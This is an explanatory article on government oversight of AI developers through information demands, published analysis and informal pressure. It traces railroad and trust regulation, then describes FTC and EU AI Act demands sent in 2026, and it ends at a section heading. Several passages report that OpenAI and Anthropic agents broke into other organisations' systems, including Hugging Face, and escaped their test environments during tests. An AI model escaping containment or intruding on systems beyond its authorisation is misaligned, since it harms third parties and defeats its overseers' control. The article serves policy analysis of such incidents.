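# Government oversight of AI developers through information demands, published analysis and informal pressure

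## What oversight without direct orders is, and where it came from

Oversight without direct orders is a way for a government to influence companies it cannot or does not want to command. Officials compel a company to hand over information, publish what they learn, ask for particular changes and keep the option of suing. Massachusetts and later the US federal government developed this method for overseeing railroads and industrial trusts between 1869 and 1915. Governments could use the same method with developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who know far more about their own systems than any official does.

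### The four steps

Oversight without direct orders begins with an information demand, a legally binding requirement to hand over documents, data, answers or testimony. This is usually a subpoena, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. Legislators can also pass a mandatory disclosure law, which requires companies to publish specified information or file it with an authority without being asked. Officials then issue published analysis, which consists of their own findings, comparisons between companies, and recommendations. They also apply informal pressure through letters, meetings, requests and public statements meant to change a company's conduct. The litigation threat, the prospect that an authority will sue if the company does nothing, backs up all of these measures.

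The company has to answer the demand but does not have to change its conduct. Suppose an authority demands a developer's test results, and they show that users can easily get round one of a model's safeguards. The developer would break the law by withholding the results, but it might be legally free to leave the safeguard as it is, even after the authority has published the weakness and written to the chief executive about it. A lawsuit can force a repair only if the developer's conduct breaks some other law, so without such a law the authority cannot credibly threaten to sue. Even where one applies, a judge orders the repair, and only after the authority has proved its case.

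Licensing works differently, because a company needs the authority's permission to operate and can lose it later. Binding conduct rules also go further. If a rule forbids releasing a model that fails a certain test, releasing it is an offence, whatever anyone recommended. Self-regulation is at the other end, because a company decides what to test and publish, and may stop when it likes. These distinctions are less clear in practice, since a polite request from an official who can also revoke a licence is hard to tell from a direct order.

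### What there is to ask an AI developer about

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of work, including writing, programming and analysing images. Each law defines the term differently, so a company can count as a frontier developer in one jurisdiction but not in another.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Officials can use it as a rough guide to how capable a model may be. It is more practical to use than capability itself because anyone who knows how many chips a developer is using, how fast they run and for how long can estimate it before training ends.

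An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or spend a week trying to persuade it to answer questions it should refuse. The result depends heavily on the tools and the number of attempts the testers allow. Developers tie evaluations to a safety framework, a published statement of the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold.

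An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts outside its authorisation or comes close to doing either. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaks into a network without permission, or tries to and fails. Near misses count because they can expose the same fault with less harm.

### The Massachusetts railroad board

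In 1869 the Massachusetts legislature set up a three-member Board of Railroad Commissioners. The governor appointed the members for staggered three-year terms, and nobody who worked for a railroad in the state or held its stock could serve. *The Novice Administrative State* (2022), a history of American regulatory commissions, calls the board the first permanent railroad commission and says it raised few legal questions because it was "merely investigatory". Commissions with stronger powers spent years in court. In 1890 the US Supreme Court ruled against a Minnesota law that had made a commission's railroad rates final.

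The railroads disliked the idea. According to Crafts's *State Railroad Commissions* (1883), a friendly review of the board's first ten years, the more prudent managers let the bill pass because they expected a harsher one if they defeated it.

The commissioners could demand information about any railroad's condition, management and operation at any time, along with copies of its leases, contracts and rates. They inspected the lines, set the form of the companies' annual returns and had to investigate every fatal accident. If a railroad broke the law or its charter, they gave it written notice, and if it carried on, they reported it to the attorney general, who could take it to court. If it charged too much or ran poor equipment without breaking the law, they could only recommend changes in writing and then report the matter to the legislature. Most of the board's work was therefore backed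 by the possibility of new legislation rather than a lawsuit. Crafts thought the lack of direct power was the board's "real strength", since the commissioners had to argue every recommendation well enough to win the public over.

Charles Francis Adams, grandson of one US president and great-grandson of another, did most of the arguing. He had become known for his articles on railroads and reputedly wrote the bill. He sat on the board for ten years and wrote its reports. In 1874 he described the board as "a species of lens" that focused scattered public opinion on a single corporation.

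The commissioners had uneven influence over rates. When they urged all the railroads to charge less, a few lowered their rates somewhat. The commissioners had far more success with individual complaints, for which they held a hearing and wrote out their reasons. According to Crafts, hardly any railroad refused one of these recommendations, though some settled on an alternative that satisfied the complainants.

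Managers who resisted the general appeal said that their rates barely covered running costs and fair dividends. The commissioners could not check this against the annual returns, because every company kept its books differently. Some counted permanent improvements as running costs, and comparisons between lines produced absurd results. The board asked the legislature for power to prescribe one system of accounts. The legislature agreed, and a supervisor worked out the details with the auditors of the principal railroads. The rule was binding, but it governed the form of the information, and the board's power to demand information had been of little use without it. Commissioners from other states later took up a similar system.

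Adams did not always think recommendations would be enough. From 1871 to 1873 the board proposed that the state take over a railroad and run it at low rates, to force the private lines to lower theirs. The legislature refused. By 1874 Adams told a lecture audience that intelligent public opinion was the best regulator for American conditions. He may have believed this, or he may have been making the best of the powers he had.

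### The Revere collision

The board's best-known case began on a Saturday evening in August 1871. Adams's account, *The Revere Catastrophe* (1879), describes a company overwhelmed by holiday traffic. The Eastern Railroad was running 192 trains a day that week on a timetable built for 152, and it did not use the telegraph to direct them. When a locomotive broke down at Lynn, a single-track rule held a line of trains at a junction outside Boston until the late train had come through. A slow local then set off with the Portland express close behind it, and each crew was mistaken about where the other was. The local stopped at Revere with two plain red lanterns on its rear. The driver of the express saw them from about 800 feet away, but the hand-brakes had slowed his train only to about ten miles an hour when it hit. Adams counted 29 dead and 57 injured, while Crafts gives the number of dead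 as 31.

Adams took evidence from the Eastern's staff. According to American Heritage's *The Great Rail Wreck At Revere*, the superintendent, Jeremiah Prescott, still maintained that train orders should not be sent by telegraph. A conductor testified that he had often complained about the hand-brakes, and that Prescott had always told him to do the best he could. Adams then called men from other railroads, whose testimony made it hard for the Eastern to argue that nothing better existed. They said their lines had been using George Westinghouse's air brake for between a few months and nearly two years, and an official of the Old Colony line said it had started using the telegraph in 1857.

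Adams also objected to exaggeration by the railroads' critics. The reformer Wendell Phillips was telling public meetings that the collision was deliberate murder. Other speakers claimed that nothing of the kind could happen in Europe, and the board published official statistics to refute them. The board also agreed a new code of operating rules with the managers of some of the main lines and recommended it to all the others. It pressed for air brakes, stronger cars, wider use of the telegraph and the block system, which keeps a length of empty track between trains.

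No railroad had to do any of this. The Eastern changed its management, and the new general manager brought in dispatching by telegraph. The company took up the air brake, an electric block system and the Miller platform, a stronger form of car construction. Elsewhere the resistance was stiff, and Adams recalled presidents and superintendents who insisted with some indignation that their old hand-brakes were better than Westinghouse's. The returns to the board nevertheless record a steady retreat:

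| Equipment on Massachusetts railroads | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives with train-brakes | 93 (1872) | 313 (1874) |
| Cars with train-brakes | 415 (1872) | 997 (1874) |
| Cars with the Miller platform | 778 of 1,548 (1873) | 1,685 of 1,792 (1878) |

In 1877 the commissioners reported that the air brake was in general use. They added that in two years and eight months only one passenger in the state had died in a railroad accident through no fault of his own, and that he died because a company had not fitted the brake to all its passenger cars.

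We can only guess how much of this was the board's doing, because we have no figures from a state without such a board. The collision cost the Eastern about half a million dollars in damages, and the newspapers kept up the pressure. Crafts thought managers had woken up to the danger of "draining their treasuries", and he claimed only that the improvements probably came much earlier than they would have without the board's constant urging. Adams credited the disaster, more than anything else, for the safer years that followed. It seems fair to say that the collision caused the alarm and that the commissioners then proposed a list of things to do about it, which the speakers at the public meetings had not done.

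The other doubt is whether the board sided with the railroads. Adams was later president of a railroad, the Union Pacific, from 1884 to 1890, according to WEHD's *Charles Francis Adams Jr*. McCraw, in *Adams and the Sunshine Commission* (1984), notes that as a commissioner Adams had warned against trespassing on the prerogatives of business management, and that he was also a greedy speculator on the stock market. None of this proves that he was lenient with the railroads. Stronger evidence comes from Crafts, who admired the board. He reports that the railroads came to value it as protection, because it rejected unreasonable complaints, headed off laws they disliked and served as "a buffer" between them and an angry public.

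A board that cannot give orders needs companies to cooperate, and one way to get their cooperation is to be useful to them. This need also gives the board a reason to avoid asking for anything they would flatly refuse. Conditions in Massachusetts also favoured the arrangement. The state had reserved the right to control its railroads, no giant company dominated it, and governors had picked commissioners on merit, though Crafts complains that the governor had abandoned this practice by 1883.

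### The Bureau of Corporations

Three decades later Theodore Roosevelt wanted something similar for the large industrial corporations, then generally called trusts. In February 1903 Congress created a Bureau of Corporations inside the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The statute, quoted at length in *United States v. Armour & Co* (Judge Humphrey, 1906), let the bureau's commissioner investigate any corporation in interstate commerce except railroads and other common carriers. He could subpoena witnesses and documents and put people under oath, and federal courts could punish a refusal as contempt, but he could not order a company to do anything else.

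The Bureau's head could not decide what to publish either. *Progressive Era Conceptions of the Corporation* (Hutchison, 2017) traces this limit to a change made in the conference committee. An early draft would have had the Bureau make its findings public, but Senator Knute Nelson, acting for Roosevelt, added an amendment under which the Bureau reported to the president, who chose how much the public would see. Roosevelt distinguished "good" trusts, which cooperated with the government, from "bad" ones, which fought it, and the amendment allowed him to treat them accordingly. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the commissioners' reports had gone to the legislature every year whether or not a governor liked them.

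The first commissioner, James Garfield, preferred cooperation to conflict. Between 1904 and 1906 he reached private understandings with a number of large corporations, many of them controlled by the bank J.P. Morgan & Co. A company opened its internal records to the Bureau, and if Garfield's staff found a breach of federal law, they would warn the management and give it time to change its practices before anyone brought an antitrust case. The Bureau got records without a dispute, and some companies may well have changed their practices, but outsiders could not know because the understandings did not provide for publication. The arrangement also depended on the goodwill of one administration, and no statute obliged the next one to honour it.

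Garfield did not think this was enough either. In his 1904 report he asked Congress to require every corporation in interstate commerce to hold a federal licence, with conditions on its organisation and management. Roosevelt endorsed the idea in 1906, but Congress never passed it. Hutchison argues that this was because supporters of federal control disagreed about whether it should restrain big corporations or help them.

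The Bureau had its clearest effect with a report it published in 1906 on the transportation of petroleum. Congress put recommendations from the report into the Hepburn Act, a railroad law passed that year, and the Justice Department used it in the prosecution that broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The report supplied facts that Congress and the Justice Department, which had the power to give orders, had lacked. Published analysis is supposed to work differently, by embarrassing a company into changing course.

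### The meatpackers' immunity

The Bureau's worst failure came from its own information demands. In March 1904 (date from the case report on vLex), the House of Representatives adopted a resolution directing Garfield to investigate the beef industry. Members wanted to know why the gap between cattle and fresh beef prices was so wide, and whether an illegal combination explained it. Garfield met representatives of the packing company Armour, laid out his legal powers and demanded records. The packers took legal advice, negotiated him down to less than he had first asked for, and handed over the material. He served no subpoena and put nobody under oath. He also promised that prosecutors would not use what the packers gave him. When the Justice Department asked for the evidence, he refused until the president ordered him to provide it.

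The packers, now under indictment for conspiracy in restraint of trade, replied that the government could not prosecute them. They relied on the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody has to give evidence against himself in a criminal case. Congress can override that privilege only by granting equally broad protection in exchange. It had therefore barred the prosecution of any person over matters on which he had testified or produced evidence, and had extended that immunity to witnesses before the Bureau. Prosecutors answered that immunity covered only people who had received a subpoena and testified under oath, and that the packers had given their evidence voluntarily.

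Humphrey sided with the packers. He held that a citizen who has no right to refuse an officer's lawful demand answers under compulsion, with or without a subpoena. He thought it would be absurd to reward people who resisted to the last and punish those who obeyed at once. Prosecutors warned that guilty men would now rush to the Bureau with their evidence to gain immunity. Humphrey replied that anyone who came unasked would be a volunteer, without immunity, and that Congress had created the Bureau chiefly to inform new legislation. The individual defendants went free, but their companies did not, because the Supreme Court had decided that same March, in *Hale v. Henkel*, that corporations could not claim a witness's privilege against self-incrimination.

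Humphrey acknowledged that the government could not appeal the ruling. The headline of the Nebraska Independent's *Makes the Law a Farce* (1906) came from Roosevelt's reaction. He protested that everyone had thought the immunity covered only people who gave evidence under subpoena.

On the judge's reading, Garfield's demand meant that the people it was aimed at could no longer be prosecuted. The episode also made it riskier for companies to cooperate. A commissioner had promised how the government would use their records and the president had overruled him, which gave the next company a reason to hold its records back until he served a subpoena. An authority that wants frank answers from a developer's engineers, and may also want to take someone to court, has to settle which evidence prosecutors can use before it starts asking questions.

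The Bureau lasted until 1915, when the new Federal Trade Commission took over its staff and unfinished investigations. Joseph Davies, the last commissioner of corporations, became the Commission's first chairman, and his deputy Francis Walker became its chief economist. The Commission can still compel companies to provide information.

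## Legal powers to demand information from AI developers

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it gave the agency much the same power to question companies that the Bureau of Corporations had held, along with the power to bring cases. The FTC now handles competition and consumer protection in most of the US economy, including AI. In August 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), gained a power to question AI developers specifically, and it used that power within weeks.

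### Two kinds of FTC demand

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to answer written questions about its business, usually under oath, even if it does not suspect the company of wrongdoing. The FTC uses these orders to study an industry and normally produces a report. In 2024 it used them to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent them to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, and asked how they measure the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

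The FTC uses civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to investigate whether somebody has broken the law. A demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. It must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may violate. A commissioner must sign it, under a resolution in which the FTC has authorised the investigation. These resolutions can be very broad. One that the FTC approved in November 2023 covers products and services that use AI and is valid for ten years, so staff can demand information from a developer without asking the commissioners to vote again.

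A developer that receives a section 6(b) order from the FTC can expect the study to end in a report, while a civil investigative demand may lead to a lawsuit. But the FTC can also open an investigation based on what it learns from such a study, so a company's lawyers will treat both kinds of demand with care.

### From drafting to enforcement

FTC staff first decide what to ask for, and their definitions matter as much as their questions. Suppose they want to know how often a developer's agents have escaped from test environments. If they ask for "all safety incidents", the developer may hand over only the cases its staff labelled that way. If they ask for every log in which an agent tried to reach the internet, they may get millions of files they cannot compare with another company's. The Massachusetts commissioners had the same trouble with railroad accounts.

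After a company receives a civil investigative demand, its lawyers must meet FTC staff to discuss it, usually within two weeks. The two sides negotiate deadlines, the period the demand covers and whose emails the company must search. The company then hands over material in batches, lists any documents it is withholding as confidential legal advice, and certifies that its response is complete.

A company that still objects normally has 20 days to petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. The FTC publishes these petitions, which gives a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet a reason to settle its objections privately. If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order compliance, because it cannot punish the company directly. The company is in contempt only if it defies the judge's order. Refusing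 a section 6(b) order can also bring a daily penalty, but Congress set this at $100 in 1914 and it has risen only with inflation, so it would matter little to a company with billions in revenue.

If the dispute gets to court, the company will probably lose. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later demanded detailed reports on how they were complying. Morton Salt refused, arguing that the agency was fishing for evidence. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or just to make sure there hasn't been one. Even "official curiosity" was reason enough. The Court held that a demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably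 relevant.

He accepted that a demand could be so sweeping and so unrelated to the inquiry that it exceeded the agency's power. A developer might argue, for example, that the design of its chips has nothing to do with whether it misled its customers. It would find it harder to argue that the FTC cannot ask about an AI agent's break-in because the victim was another company, not a consumer. Judges usually leave the question of whether the law covers the conduct until the agency has gathered its evidence and brought a case.

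The Paperwork Reduction Act also limits studies. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, after two rounds of public comment. This takes months and lets the president's staff influence what the agency asks. The rule does not apply to investigations of particular companies, and the FTC often avoids it in studies by choosing nine companies or fewer. A study of only the companies that train frontier models would not need approval, because there are so few of them, but it could if the FTC also put the same questions to the cloud companies that host the models and the outside firms that test them.

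The FTC also has to keep much of what it collects secret, whereas the Massachusetts board had relied on publicity. It may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, whichever kind of demand it used. Reports based on section 6(b) orders therefore tend to combine the companies' answers or leave out their names. The FTC cannot release documents from an investigation in response to a freedom-of-information request, and it can pass them to other law-enforcement agencies only if they promise to keep them confidential. It can use the documents in court and can give them to Congress, though it has to tell the company if Congress gets them. If an investigation ends without a lawsuit, the public may learn almost nothing from it.

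In 1970 Congress largely fixed one problem from the Bureau's time by ending the automatic immunity that had protected the meatpackers from prosecution. An engineer can still refuse to answer the FTC's questions, but must now do so on Fifth Amendment grounds before immunity becomes available. The FTC then needs the attorney general's approval to compel the testimony, so it can no longer grant immunity by accident.

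### The October 2026 demands

On Wednesday 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, first reported the demands the next morning, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported a spokesperson's confirmation. The FTC had opened the investigation in the summer and acknowledged it two weeks before sending the demands.

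Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relied on Curi's report. The FTC asked for records of past incidents, product safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and documents on the risks of agents. It wants to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that behave unpredictably, and whether they misled anyone about what their products can do or how safe they are. Most of these details come from one unnamed person who spoke to Curi.

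The marketing materials may be the most useful part. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but no federal law makes it an offence for a developer to run a test badly. If a company told customers that its agents stay within their instructions, and its incident files show that its staff knew otherwise, the FTC could use the two sets of documents together, but not either alone, to begin building a deception case.

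Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also reported that the FTC plans to question senior executives under oath and to send demands to third parties later. Third parties could be valuable witnesses because an organisation that an agent broke into has its own logs, which investigators can check against the developer's account. CBS News appears to be mistaken in writing that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. Executives who receive a civil investigative demand testify to the FTC's own investigators, and congressional committees issue their own subpoenas.

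The FTC declined to comment further. If OpenAI or Anthropic objects, the first public sign will probably be a petition to narrow the demand. Otherwise the public may hear nothing until the FTC sues, settles or closes the investigation, which can take a long time. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about false statements its chatbot had made about real people. Two years later, the agency had still announced no result.

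In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable for the harm if the test leads to a hack, The News International reported. His statement puts some pressure on developers before the FTC has proved anything.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance.

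Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep and anything else needed to assess its compliance. The Commission does not need a judge's permission or evidence of a violation. According to a law firm's guide on Mondaq, each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

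Article 91, as the EU adopted it in 2024, obliges providers of AI models to supply the information the AI Office requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not. There has been some confusion over this duty because the guide says that nobody has to answer a "simple" request, as opposed to one the AI Office makes by formal decision. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that the AI Office called its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information". But the guide's remark is about AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models.

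If a provider ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission can send another, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The best reading is that a provider has to answer the first request but in practice is unlikely to be fined unless it also ignores a second.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for giving a misleading answer or no answer. This is a much stronger incentive to comply than the FTC's daily penalty, but it also gives lawyers a reason to answer only what the Commission asked.

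If a provider's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work, and it may need them, because only about 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety when Agence Europe reported on its capacity in 2026. After an evaluation, the Commission can order the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Knowing this probably makes companies more willing to answer its questions.

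### The EU's requests from August to December 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then the office had been "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while the guide on Mondaq gives 29 August. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, so the later date cannot be right.

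| Date in 2026 | Who received questions | What the AI Office asked about |
|---|---|---|
| From 24 August | Some providers of the most advanced models | Security, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release |
| Late August | More than 30 AI companies | Compliance with copyright rules and missing summaries of training data |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe |

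Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. The AI Office also wanted to know what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders. She said it did not write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. The AI Office used its legal power to send the copyright letters to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal requests.

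The public learned only on 14 October who had received the security questions. Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin without naming the recipients. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic and connected the requests to the summer's hacks. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had reviewed documents the two companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, repeated the claim but noted that her publication had not verified it.

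The speech may not have announced anything new, since Virkkunen listed the same topics as in August. Five days before the speech, the European Commission had called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the AI Act, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. She told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Those requests were probably the August letters.

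The Commission has not published its reasons for finding the voluntary documents insufficient, but Virkkunen came close to explaining them in Lisbon in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It did not know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November, while still analysing their answers to the first set.

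A company can answer a demand only as well as its records allow. If a developer did not log what an agent did after it got onto the internet, a fine will not produce those records. But if a company cannot say how many of its agents have escaped, the AI Office could still conclude that it is not monitoring them well enough.

The requests may soon lead to formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the Commission was planning to open proceedings in December or possibly January. They date the questions about incidents to October, which does not match what Virkkunen said in Lisbon. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

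### Does the AI Act cover models under test?

The hacks happened during tests, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these incidents. That would affect information demands as well as any later penalty, because Article 91 lets the Commission demand information to check compliance with the Act. If the Act did not apply, a developer could argue that it had no duty to answer.

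A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform that OpenAI's agents attacked. This is a sensible policy, since the exemption was presumably meant for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to find in the text of the rules. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in.

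Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the Act also makes an exception for tests in real-world conditions, which it does cover. But this exception applies to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to leave it.

Bloomberg reports a different argument that seems more promising, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both companies already sell powerful models in the EU, so they have duties to assess and reduce risks, and both have signed the EU's code of practice on how to meet those duties. The Commission could say that it is examining how well they do this, and that an escaped agent is evidence that they do it badly. The argument would be stronger if the escaped model, or a very similar one, was already on sale in Europe at the time.

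In the United States, a company would struggle to raise this objection so early, because under *Morton Salt* judges usually enforce the demand first and decide what the law covers later. EU courts have not yet had to consider the question for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the requests, perhaps because refusing would have looked very bad a few months after the hacks.

### Demands as retaliation

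The strongest objection to an information demand in the United States is that officials sent it in retaliation for protected speech. The First Amendment forbids such retaliation, even though *Morton Salt* allows an agency to investigate out of curiosity.

The main recent case involves Media Matters for America, a media watchdog, which reported in November 2023 that X, Elon Musk's social network, was placing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi content. Attorneys general in Texas and Missouri opened investigations into Media Matters, and federal courts blocked both. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand for financial records and sensitive journalistic material, according to Sullum's highly critical article, *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* (2026). The FTC gave no reason at first, but said after Media Matters sued that it was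 investigating possible illegal boycotts by advertisers.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that "retaliatory animus" had probably motivated it (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025). Ferguson's own conduct had made this easier to believe. Sullum notes that before becoming chairman, Ferguson had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and boasted of standing up to "the radical left", and that he then hired several fierce critics of Media Matters as senior staff.

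The FTC also argued that Media Matters had sued too early, and that a company should wait to raise its objections until the agency asks a court to enforce the demand. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026), which summarises the group's brief in the case, replied that the FTC might never go to court. The recipient would then face an unanswered demand indefinitely, without a ruling on whether it was lawful. For a small organisation, most of the harm could come from legal bills and worry about exposing confidential sources.

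The Supreme Court was considering a similar question about First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed the group's records, including donor information, and lower courts held that First Choice's challenge was premature because no state court had yet enforced the subpoena. The Supreme Court ruled for First Choice in spring 2026. Media Matters immediately argued that the decision supported its own right to sue early (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

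The appeals court never ruled on the injunction. In October 2025 it refused to suspend Sooknanan's order, and the following April its judges questioned the FTC's lawyer sharply. The FTC then tried to withdraw its appeal before settling, according to Media Matters' president in The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*, confirmed on 4 May that the FTC had withdrawn the demand and promised never to send a similar one. Media Matters won completely, but the settlement left other organisations without a binding appeals-court decision on the injunction.

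An AI developer would probably struggle to make the same argument about the October demands. The FTC wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after both had admitted that their agents had hacked other organisations, and any consumer-protection agency might want to know more about that. The argument would be stronger if officials had attacked a developer for criticising the government's AI policy and then sent a demand to that company alone. A judge might block such a demand even if its safety questions were good, and the agency could lose a year. Officials should therefore be careful about what they say in public and should ask comparable companies the same questions.

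Courts have not yet settled what happens when the agency drops its demand. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also accused the FTC of retaliation, and the FTC withdrew its subpoena. In August 2026 the agency told the appeals court in Washington that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm from the withdrawn subpoena (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in early October (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). If they accept the FTC's argument, an agency could send a demand to frighten a critic, then withdraw it when the critic sues, making it much harder for the critic to get an injunction against another such demand.

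## How mandatory disclosure changes what firms do

The FTC must keep confidential most of what companies tell it, whereas a mandatory disclosure law makes companies publish information in the hope that people outside government will respond to it. Researchers have tested whether such laws work for restaurants, water suppliers, factories and hospitals, with mixed results. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same approach to influence frontier developers.

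### From publication to a change in conduct

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared eight American disclosure systems, including company accounts, nutrition labels and warnings about chemicals at work. They concluded that these systems are effective only when the information becomes part of the everyday decision-making routines of both the people who use it and the company that publishes it.

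Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil later described this process as an "action cycle" in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). A company publishes information, and someone reads it, understands it and makes a different decision. The company notices and changes its conduct. For example, if a restaurant has to put a hygiene grade in its window, a passer-by may see a C and eat next door. The owner sees the empty tables and cleans the kitchen. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the book, applies the same cycle to newer technology.

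The cycle can stop at any point. A passer-by might not notice the restaurant's inspection card, or might have nowhere else to eat. The owner might blame the weather for the empty tables, or find it easier to win over the inspector than to clean the kitchen.

Disclosure laws also tend to start out weak. Legislators often pass them in a hurry after a crisis. The companies that will bear the cost follow the bill closely, while each member of the public stands to gain only a little and soon loses interest.

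### Why companies don't volunteer everything

There is an economic argument that such laws should be unnecessary. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how companies could end up disclosing their quality without any law, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers run the same test of their models' safeguards and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. If none publishes its score, customers assume that every model has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 beat that average, so they publish. Customers now assume that the other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and customers can work out that the remaining developer did worst.

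Voluntary disclosure works only if customers know that every developer ran the test. Otherwise a silent developer may have no result, and one that expects a bad score can avoid testing. Developers also have to publish truthfully, and publishing must have few drawbacks for them. A developer with good results might withhold them because they would show competitors how its safeguards work or show attackers which weaknesses to target.

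Voluntary disclosure also depends on customers assuming the worst about a company that publishes nothing, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and the other guessed it. Players tended to hide low numbers, but the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough when a number was hidden. In 2000, Alan Mathios found something similar in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat salad dressings carried them anyway and most fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some shoppers had not worked out what the missing labels meant.

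Even if unravelling worked perfectly, it would reveal only what buyers care about. A company buying a coding assistant wants to know whether the assistant writes good code. The company has much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to help make a weapon, so a developer would lose few sales by keeping quiet about that risk. This is the best argument for a disclosure law on catastrophic risk, but it also means legislators can't expect customers to do much with the information.

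### Restaurants and tap water

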